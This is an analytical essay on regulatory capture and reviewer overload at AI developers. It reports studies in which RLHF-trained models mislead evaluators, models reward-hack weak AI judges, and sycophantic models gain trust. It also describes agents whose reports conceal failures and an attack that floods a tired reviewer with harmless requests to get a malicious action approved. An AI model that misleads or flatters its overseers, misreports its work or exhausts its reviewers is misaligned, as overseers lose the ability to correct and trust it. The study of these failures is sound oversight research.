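Owning shares in the company can give safety staff a financial reason to favour either releasing a model or delaying it. Suppose a safety researcher owns $1 million of shares and is deciding whether to recommend delaying a release. The delay would lower the share price by 2%, which would cost the researcher $20,000. Releasing the model carries a 5% chance of a scandal that would lower the price by 30%, an expected cost of $15,000. On average, the researcher would lose slightly less money from release. If the chance of a scandal were 10%, the expected cost would be $30,000, and the researcher would lose less from delay. Ownership can therefore make staff more careful about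 risks to the company, but it gives them no reason to care about harm to outsiders that the company never has to pay for.

In-house checkers may also be right and still have little effect, like the credit-rating agency's surveillance team before 2008. The equivalent failure at an AI developer would be a safety team that finds a dangerous ability in a model but cannot stop the model's release.

Developers sometimes publish embarrassing findings. In September 2026, after identifying six new incidents, OpenAI released a plan for reporting incidents publicly, with outside auditors for the more complex cases. But the plan is voluntary, and nobody outside a company can compare the incidents it publishes with those it withholds. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that such transparency is "only based on their goodwill".

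Employees who disagree with their company can go outside it, for example by using the channel the EU AI Office has opened for whistleblowers to report suspected violations. They can also resign in protest, which makes their concern more credible, but the company then loses a careful employee. Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, though the resignation may not have caused them.

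### Have researchers found capture in AI policy?

Several studies show that the industry has many ways to influence AI policy. They provide much less evidence that it has changed particular decisions.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence US policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen identified agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry influence over academic research and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews show where informed people expect influence, and they may notice things that no public record contains. But the sample is small, and the counts show how many experts raised each form of influence, not how powerful it is. For example, only seven mentioned deference to the industry's status, perhaps because that form of capture is hard to notice.

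*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The mechanisms range from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around major AI summits and negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

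The results depended heavily on how the researchers found the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, or ten articles in all. Two people read each of the 100 articles. At first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles, and for 35 their choices did not overlap. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped labels they could not agree on. This makes the final list more careful, but another team might still produce a different one.

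Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Many of their examples also don't involve an overseer yielding to a company. A company that breaks copyright law, for example, may be avoiding regulation without having captured anyone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which they also cite, comes closer to showing a changed decision. Industry participated in the drafting, and the code reportedly became weaker at each stage until its human rights protections were optional. To show that companies caused this, researchers would need to trace the changes to them and rule out other pressures, such as objections from national governments.

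Career data have similar limits. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), written for a campaign group, follows officials who moved to the AI industry. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examines 27 former chief AI officers, who managed federal agencies' own use of AI. It finds that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. This weakens the idea that people commonly use these posts to switch into industry, but someone who came from a technology company and returned to one would also count as reinforcing an existing career. Neither source shows whether the officials treated future employers more generously while in office.

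*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined information capture using 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that comments alone lead to information capture. The study does not cover private meetings, where companies may still supply information.

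It is also hard to tell whether comments change rules. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 US federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also cite work finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. This second finding is closer to evidence that comments change decisions, but it concerns US rulemaking in general.

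Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used a simulation to explore what happens when an evaluator earns money from the developers it scores. Six simulated developers compete for customers over 40 rounds. In the version with a commercial evaluator, developers can pay to submit several versions of a model and publish the best score, and can buy early information about new tests. The evaluator never falsifies a result, but paying for more attempts still raises scores, because each score includes some luck:

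**expected best score ≈ average + spread × √(2 ln N)**

Here N is the number of attempts, and the spread is the standard deviation of the luck in each score. For ten attempts, the formula gives an advantage of 2.1 standard deviations, which is too high because the formula overestimates when N is small. If the luck follows a bell curve, the exact advantage is about 1.5 standard deviations. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions privately on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before releasing Llama 4.

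The simulation was inconclusive about how a commercial evaluator affects the market. When developers followed fixed rules, the market became more concentrated on average over 30 runs, but the result could easily be due to chance. When language models made the decisions, it became less concentrated, but there were only two such runs. In both, scores also moved slightly further from what customers experienced. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it contains no evidence about what any real evaluator has done.

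None of this evidence is as strong as the research on patent examiners and their future employers. AI overseers make far fewer decisions and publish few of them, so researchers would find capture hard to detect with current data even if it were common.

### Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

Some critics think the greater danger is that AI companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. This follows from Stigler's theory that industries often want regulation. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it on compliance, while one with $20 million spends 25%. The large company might welcome an annoying rule if its smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

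Large developers may also shape what counts as safe. They employ many of the experts who write technical standards, so a standard can end up describing what those companies already do. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge showing that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms.

Rules can also favour some dangers over others. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed feared weak or absent regulation, but also regulation that puts too much weight on certain goals. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has similarly urged the Commission not to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. A developer might prefer questions about a hypothetical catastrophe to questions about discrimination or copyright today, though a hacking incident has already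 happened at Hugging Face.

The companies' behaviour supports the argument only in part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, but Meta refused. Birhane and colleagues found that "regulation stifles innovation" was the most common argument used to justify industry influence. They also cite a campaign fund, backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. These companies would have little reason to fight regulation this hard if it reliably protected them. They could still oppose binding rules in general while trying to shape those that seem unavoidable.

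Small companies do not always want less enforcement. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology firms, complained that Europe had responded to the Hugging Face incident with "silence". Its members use large companies' models and may be harmed when those models fail.

How much a rule favours incumbents depends on its design. The EU places its extra safety duties on the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Illinois audits apply only to large frontier developers. Neither would apply to a start-up building a small medical tool. The burden would fall mainly on the incumbents and the few challengers close to catching up with them, and those challengers might have good reason to complain.

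A rule that helps large companies can still be worth having. Small companies find it harder than large ones to afford drug trials, but governments tightened the testing of new drugs after thalidomide caused thousands of deaths and birth defects. The case against an AI safety rule is much stronger if the rule raises rivals' costs without reducing harm. That objection applies more to voluntary standards that only describe what large developers already do than to an independent audit that can find faults in those developers' models.

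## Can an AI system win over its own overseers?

Companies, clients and prospective employers can make an overseer more lenient. An AI system might do the same to the people who check it, even if its developer didn't intend it. Training can reward answers that convince reviewers instead of answers that are right. People may trust a system more because it agrees with them. Overseers may also come to rely on AI to learn what an AI system has done.

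### Training on approval

Developers commonly train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss a certain kind of mistake, training can reward answers that contain it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's answers harder to judge. They used it to train small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Then 45 evaluators judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which was which. The evaluators had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

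| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings for this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general public preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after the training, although the model was hardly more accurate. Each reading question had only two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. The evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they were not putting in less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

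These results look much weaker after a re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training software had cut the reading passages so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that predicted ratings never received the passages. Training could therefore reward little except sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy in one of the two reading set-ups rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

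Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and the newer model did not show the problem even with the shortened passages, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation. The programming result is less affected. The software also cut short roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect.

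Wen's team replied, in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that they had withheld the passages to imitate real evaluators, who often lack time to check long documents. The comparison partly fits overloaded reviewers, who may well approve work without opening the underlying files. But it also means the experiment tested training under very poor supervision rather than ordinary RLHF.

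Later experiments have found similar problems, though with AI in place of human reviewers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using approval from a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. Approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked early and then fell. The judge also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the researchers never changed it. This happened faster with an even weaker judge. Training the model to also act as a critic, arguing against its own answers, slowed the decline. But without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing at length, whether or not the answer was right.

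*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models directly for changing a listener's beliefs. In tests with a listener set to be "stubborn", invented claims rose from about one per conversation to more than six. Models trained against a stubborn listener also used false information more consistently than those trained against a neutral one. A more sceptical reviewer may therefore not help if training rewards the model for overcoming that scepticism by any means.

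Evidence also comes from real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's rating data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in production systems. They doubt only that the 2024 experiment shows how often ordinary training on paid evaluators' ratings does so.

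There is good evidence that training an AI system against a weak judge can make the judge less reliable, but the evidence that this has happened to human reviewers comes mainly from one flawed experiment.

### Do people trust a system that agrees with them?

*Sycophancy* is excessive agreement or flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than the humans did. In online forum posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

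The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model that did one or the other. After these live chats, people who had received endorsement:

- felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right;
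- were 10% less willing to repair the relationship;
- rated the replies about 9% higher for quality;
- trusted the model roughly 6 to 9% more;
- rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

Participants often described the agreeable model as "objective" or "fair", though it was only endorsing what they had done.

This is strong evidence that agreement affects trust, but weaker evidence about oversight, because nobody in the experiments was checking an AI system's work. The experiments also compared the agreeing model with a disapproving one, because participants tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from people trusting a critic less rather than trusting a flatterer more.

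The findings apply most directly to a user who both directs an agent and approves its actions. Suppose a programmer proposes a quick but unsafe way to store passwords, and the agent calls it a sensible plan. The programmer then has to review their own idea, and the agent's approval seems to confirm it.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related patterns in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs or to replace the user's own moral judgments and personal decisions. On a four-level scale, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Claude usually did this by endorsing what the user already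 thought rather than inventing facts.

Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. The lower rate in software development is mildly reassuring about programmers who supervise agents, but the study measured influence on users, not whether they overlooked faults in code.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values on the AI's advice, probably because many of them had already expressed regret. User ratings therefore offer little protection against influence that users don't notice.

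The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. People who enjoy being agreed with may also be more likely to seek out conversations in which the AI agrees with them.

### Seeing the work through another model

An overseer who has too much output to read may ask a second model to read it. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, has also written that staff are "rapidly increasing their dependence on the models even to perceive the world". Bodkin and colleagues quote another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says there is "no choice but to ask another astra to read/use the outputs" of the first. Astra is one of the company's recent models. Roon says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

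Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published an account of the steps by which organisations adopt AI, and he places Anthropic on the third step, moving towards the fourth. On the third, people step in to manage development only in exceptional cases, and automatic reviews do much of the checking. On the fourth, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, and AI starts most of them.

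This resembles information capture, in which an overseer depends on the overseen party for facts. A regulator who relies on a company's summary can at least ask a rival or a former employee, but an overseer who asks one copy of a model about another copy's work may get an answer with the same blind spots. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' reports concealed failures or presented unsupported results. If the second model works mainly from such a report, its answer is not an independent check.

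A different model would be a more independent reader, but might still be easy to sway. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested 15 language models as judges by secretly swapping the preferences they had expressed. They detected nearly all of the swaps when they could still see their earlier reasoning, but missed more than half when they could not. Under explicit social pressure, almost all of them went along with the swap. People missed 91% of the swaps in a similar test.

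Dependence on AI can still improve oversight. In Anthropic's test, an AI classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers. A researcher who reads a good AI summary may well learn more than one who skims 10,000 lines of code. The quotations show that some people at leading companies now rely on such summaries, but not how many do or how often the summaries mislead them.

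### When weak review becomes training data

A small calculation shows how the loop that Mitchell and colleagues suggest, in which careless approvals shape the next model, could begin. Suppose a model faces a hard question. It can guess confidently or admit that it doesn't know. The approval it can expect from guessing is:

**chance of being right × approval of right answers + chance of being wrong × approval of wrong answers**

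Suppose a guess has a 30% chance of being right, and reviewers approve 90% of right answers and 50% of honest admissions. If careful reviewers approve only 10% of wrong answers, they approve 34% of guesses, so training favours admissions. If tired reviewers approve 60% of wrong answers, they approve 69% of guesses, so training favours guessing. Training starts to favour guessing when reviewers approve more than about a third of wrong answers.

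The next model would then guess more and admit uncertainty less. Its reviewers would lose a warning about which answers to check, so they might approve even more wrong ones. Those approvals would go into the next round of training.

Researchers have observed parts of this loop. Raters favour agreement, and training against a weak judge can reward wrong answers. A developer who watches only the predicted ratings can also miss the damage. When Wu corrupted half of the preference data, picking answers by predicted rating worked no better than picking at random, yet the predicted ratings kept rising.

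None of these studies follows the whole loop, in which weaker review shapes a new model and that model weakens review further. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying patterns became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, a rise such a loop might produce. But they could not separate the effect of new models from changes in who gave feedback and what users were willing to disclose.

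Some evidence suggests that the loop is not automatic. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind Anthropic uses to predict preferences, which the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Using it to choose among 32 possible replies did not substantially change the share that encouraged users to hand over their judgment. Developers also train on written principles and on tasks that software can check, where a reviewer's mood makes no difference. Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove human fatigue from the loop, but Kenton and colleagues found that an AI judge can have the same weakness.

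### How this differs from capturing an official

An AI system can win over its reviewers without offering them anything or intending to influence them. A law firm that wants lenient patent examiners, by contrast, has to offer them something, if only the hope of a job. The AI system's reviewers take no bribe that an investigator could discover, so a larger penalty for corruption would not deter them. In this respect, the AI system's influence is closest to cultural capture, where overseers sincerely believe what they report.

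An official who favours one company affects only their own cases, and colleagues may be stricter. But millions of people use a popular model, so a tendency to make its mistakes look convincing could affect all of them in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at 100 million conversations a day, the rate they found would mean about 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Moving staff between teams can break up a friendship between an inspector and a factory owner, but it does little for AI reviewers if every team uses the same model.

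But scale also makes the problem easier to study and correct. A developer can put the same question to a model thousands of times and then change the model for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering update. No agency can do that with its inspectors. The obstacle may be commercial. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to remove a trait that keeps users coming back.

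### Is this just automation bias?

A sceptic could say that "capture" is a dramatic name for ordinary mistakes. The term implies that overseers come to serve the model's interests, but a model may have none. People also accept wrong suggestions from machines that have never adapted to them, such as the simulated AI that misled radiologists.

One way to test whether the problem lies in the model or only in how people treat machines is to keep the reviewer the same and change the model. If the problem lies only in how people treat machines, training a model on their approval should not make its mistakes harder to catch. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the same judge became less reliable as training went on, so the change must have come from the model. Wen and colleagues tried to show the same effect with human reviewers, so the flaws in their experiment matter a great deal.

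Sycophancy also seems to work differently from automation bias. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed that a person had written theirs. Those who believed that an AI had written it trusted it less, but its endorsement influenced their judgment of the dispute just as much, which is hard to explain as deference to machines.

The sceptic has a better case where overseers rely on AI summaries. A researcher who misses a fault because of a careless summary has simply made a mistake. It would start to look like capture if the summaries consistently made the work seem better than it was. Someone would have to read the work itself to find that out.

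## How do the failures worsen one another, and can more review do harm?

The simple chain of coverage, detection and action assumes that changing one factor leaves the others the same. In the earlier example, reviewers examine 40 of 100 harmful actions, detect 50% of those and act on 80% of what they detect, so they stop 16. If they examined all 100 at the same rates, they would stop 40.

That figure is too optimistic if the same people have to do the extra work. Suppose reviewing everything leaves them so little time and attention for each action that the detection rate falls from 50% to 15%. They then stop only 12 harmful actions (100 × 0.15 × 0.8), even though they reviewed every one.

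If the chance that reviewers act stays the same, extra coverage helps only when:

**new detection rate ÷ old detection rate > old coverage ÷ new coverage**

In the example, full review catches as much as partial review if its detection rate is 20%. Reviewers who examine two and a half times as many actions in the same hours have 40% as long for each, and 20% is 40% of the original detection rate. So full review does harm only if detection falls proportionally more than the time per case. For patent examiners it seems to have fallen less, since by a rough estimate those with half the time still refused 59% of the bad applications. It may well fall more for someone with a few seconds to review a long software change, because a glance at a tenth of the code is unlikely to reveal a tenth of the faults.

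The third factor, the chance that a reviewer acts, can fall too, because refusing takes more work than approving. If a heavier load also cut that chance from 80% to 60%, full review would stop only nine harmful actions.

### A reviewer who tires with every request

Emre Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this idea into a model of an AI agent that asks for approval. It works in four steps:

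1. Software gives each action the agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100.
2. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead automatically. The software sends the rest to a human, which is called *escalation*. A lower threshold means more escalation.
3. The reviewer takes the escalated actions in order and becomes less reliable after a certain number.
4. The harm let through is the share of all dangerous actions that either the software allows or the reviewer approves.

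Reliability here is the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. It is 1 up to a capacity of C reviews, and after that:

**reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − C), but never less than 0.2**

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore stops every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of stopping one falls to 80% by the 35th review, 60% by the 45th and 20% by the 65th, where it stays.

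Turan ran the model on 125 coding-agent actions chosen to be hard to judge. Some were disguised attacks, and some looked alarming but were harmless. By Turan's own labels, 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked, so 83 counted as dangerous.

| Reviewer capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Harm let through at the best rate | Harm let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
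| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy sends the reviewer 80 of the 125 actions and lets through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 lets through about 47.

### Why the harm is U-shaped

Total harm is lowest when the software escalates an intermediate share of actions to the reviewer. If it escalates very few, it allows many dangerous actions itself. If it escalates nearly all of them, it allows almost no dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is worn out for much of the session and approves most of what arrives.

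The curve also shows how much harm one needless request does. Suppose the software sends a harmless action to a reviewer who is still fresh, in a session long enough to wear the reviewer out. Every later action moves back one place. Forty of them fall on the declining part of the curve, and the reviewer is two percentage points less reliable on each. Across all 40, the drop in reliability adds up to 40 × 0.02 = 0.8. If half of those actions are dangerous, the reviewer will approve 0.4 more dangerous actions on average.

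An early escalation is therefore worthwhile only if the action is at least 80% as likely to be dangerous as the typical action on the declining part of the curve. An extra request at the end of the session does no harm, because no requests come after it.

How much the software should escalate depends on whether the reviewer tires. Turan first worked out the best policy for a perfectly reliable reviewer, counting a missed action that should have been blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That policy was to escalate almost everything, because the weak software could avoid missing dangerous actions only by flagging nearly all the safe ones too. With a reviewer who tires, the same software does better by escalating less.

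### How far to trust the model

Turan calls the result a direct consequence of the fatigue the model assumes, and the study involved no human reviewers. If reliability declined slowly enough, reviewing everything would be best. The model also gives the reviewer no breaks, so its predictions apply better to one long session than to a working week.

The model also starts from a generous assumption, that a fresh reviewer never misses anything. Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, which is below even the model's minimum. They did get worse as requests mounted, so the direction of Turan's curve is plausible. But fatigue explained few of their failures, so escalating fewer actions would not by itself have prevented most of them.

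The labels are another weakness, since one person decided what counted as dangerous. Turan also had a language model label the actions while playing three kinds of reviewer, from cautious to pragmatic. Agreement among the simulated reviewers was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, compared with 45 for the cautious one.

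The best escalation rates of 64% and 72% don't show what rate would be best in practice either. About two-thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so even perfect software would have escalated about two-thirds of all the actions. In a real stream where one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the best rate could be far lower.

Turan claims no new mechanism and credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes FALCON, a system that decides whether a person or an AI classifier should handle each image in a series, based partly on how many the person has already done. In one example curve, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% as they warm up, then declines towards 70%. Zhang and colleagues found that sharing the images this way worked better than leaving them all to the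 person or all to the classifier.

FALCON also simulates its people, using curves based on psychological research. The two papers therefore agree partly because they start from the same assumption, so neither independently supports the other. Someone still needs to measure how real reviewers' detection changes as the number of requests grows.

### Using the reviewer's fatigue as a weapon

If a reviewer's attention can run out, an attacker can deliberately exhaust it. Turan simulates an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity is 25. When the software escalates 88% of routine actions, adding 50 harmless actions gives the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalates 26%, the reviewer stays fresh until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions. With about 250, the attack succeeds 80% of the time under either policy, so escalating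 fewer actions only delays the problem.

A busy system can produce the same flood of requests without an attacker. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), includes oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of many agents working together. Even if each agent sends a reasonable number of requests, the person who receives them all can run out of attention.

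### How overload and capture feed each other

An overseer with too much to read will depend more on what the party it oversees provides. Suppose a reviewer notices 60% of the harmful items when reading a developer's original records. The developer's summary mentions only 30% of the harmful items, and the reviewer notices 60% of those, or 18% of the total. A reviewer who reads the original records in half of all cases and the summary in the rest detects 39% of the harmful items overall. If the volume grows until the reviewer can read the original records in only a tenth of cases, the figure drops to 22%. The developer's choice of what to include in the summary now matters much more, even though the developer has not changed the summary or offered anyone a favour.

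Relief from overload can also come with conditions. For example, the fees that fund more drug reviewers at the FDA came with deadlines. Hiring experts from industry adds capacity too, but it brings in people with friends and future employers in that industry.

Capture may in turn keep an overseer short of staff, because an overseer who reports few problems appears to need little money. A government that saw only the reports of Gujarat's factory-paid auditors would have had no obvious reason to hire more inspectors. Companies that profit from weak oversight can also lobby against the overseer's budget.

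There is less evidence for this second direction. Agencies often lack money for more ordinary reasons, and OpenAI has supported a bigger budget for the US testing centre, which does not fit the theory. No study described so far has followed one overseer through the whole cycle, from capture to underfunding to greater dependence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases a faulty sensor reading led an automatic system called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. US law has allowed this for decades, partly because the FAA does not have enough specialists to examine every part of a new aircraft.

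*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), a report by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS during certification to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The documents submitted to the agency did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on the delegated engineers and recommended that the FAA review whether the office overseeing Boeing had enough experienced staff.

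*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the delegated staff who responded reported undue pressure.

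The committee also described FAA managers who overruled their own experts and sided with Boeing, which is close to a plain case of capture. But those disputes were about rudder cables and, on another aircraft, lightning protection, so they do not explain the crashes.

The FAA was slow to act even after it knew about MCAS. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency had already sent pilots emergency instructions, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came three months later. The decision might have come from favouritism, or from an honest but mistaken belief that pilots who knew what to do would cope.

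Delegation has defenders, including a committee appointed by the transportation secretary, which concluded in January 2020 that the system was effective and worth keeping. Boeing's engineers often know an aircraft better than any official could, and flying became much safer over the many years that the FAA used delegation.

The 737 MAX case is good evidence that an overseer with too few specialists can come to depend on the company it oversees for facts. More FAA reviewers might not have helped if they had worked from the same incomplete documents. The case provides no evidence about approval fatigue, because neither inquiry traced the failure to an engineer who stopped reading after too many requests.

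### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so most accounts of what went wrong come from unnamed officials.

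The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. By 2017 it had its own walls and entrances, and satellite images from 2018 show play markings on the ground. A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school nevertheless "continued to be revalidated" as a military target.

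Then the work sped up, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times reports that staff prepared much of the target list in minutes instead of hours, using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data. CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on potential targets was badly out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets.

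Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. At Central Command, which carried out the strike, the civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. At 30 minutes a target, one person would need 500 hours to examine 1,000 targets, while ten people would need 50 hours each. But officials told the Los Angeles Times that commanders had also chosen not to involve the team. It is unclear whether its checks would have raised doubts about the school.

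### Was AI to blame?

People disagree about how much AI contributed. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's model Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. It also cites former military officials who blamed humans for supplying the software with old data. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final decision on what to strike. Nothing published so far shows that an AI system chose the school on its own.

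AI could still have weakened the human checks. Officials involved in the investigation said some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which would be automation bias. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target.

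This account is hard to reconcile with the reports that warnings did appear and commanders bypassed them, though both could be true if they concern different people or different parts of the system. A further complication is that the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that US forces had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission concluded that they acted recklessly and that the strike was a war crime. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

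### Which failures Minab shows

If the officials' accounts are right, better detection alone would have saved nobody, because people failed to act on what had already been detected. An analyst noticed the changes at the site seven years before the strike, but the finding never reached the people choosing targets. The database also displayed a warning that information was old, but those who received it prioritized speed.

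Haste is only part of the explanation. It removed several last chances to catch the wrong classification, but that error had already lasted through years of peacetime revalidation, when staff had far more time. A slower operation using the same database might have hit the school too.

The case also does not show fatigue. Staff may have learned to ignore warnings about old intelligence if most targets carried one, but the reports do not say how common the warnings were, and two sources describe a deliberate choice.

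There is also little sign of capture by industry. Several former senior officers now work for Palantir, and some of them keep the software running at Central Command's headquarters. But nobody has reported that these ties affected the choice of targets or the checks on Maven.

Other evidence also points to political pressure on the review that followed. Cohen reports that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed assessment that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. But one source said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of the previous year, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims of success. The agency's director later lost his job. Analysts who saw this would have less reason to volunteer another unwelcome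 finding, even if they had plenty of time to look for it.

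## Which remedies work?

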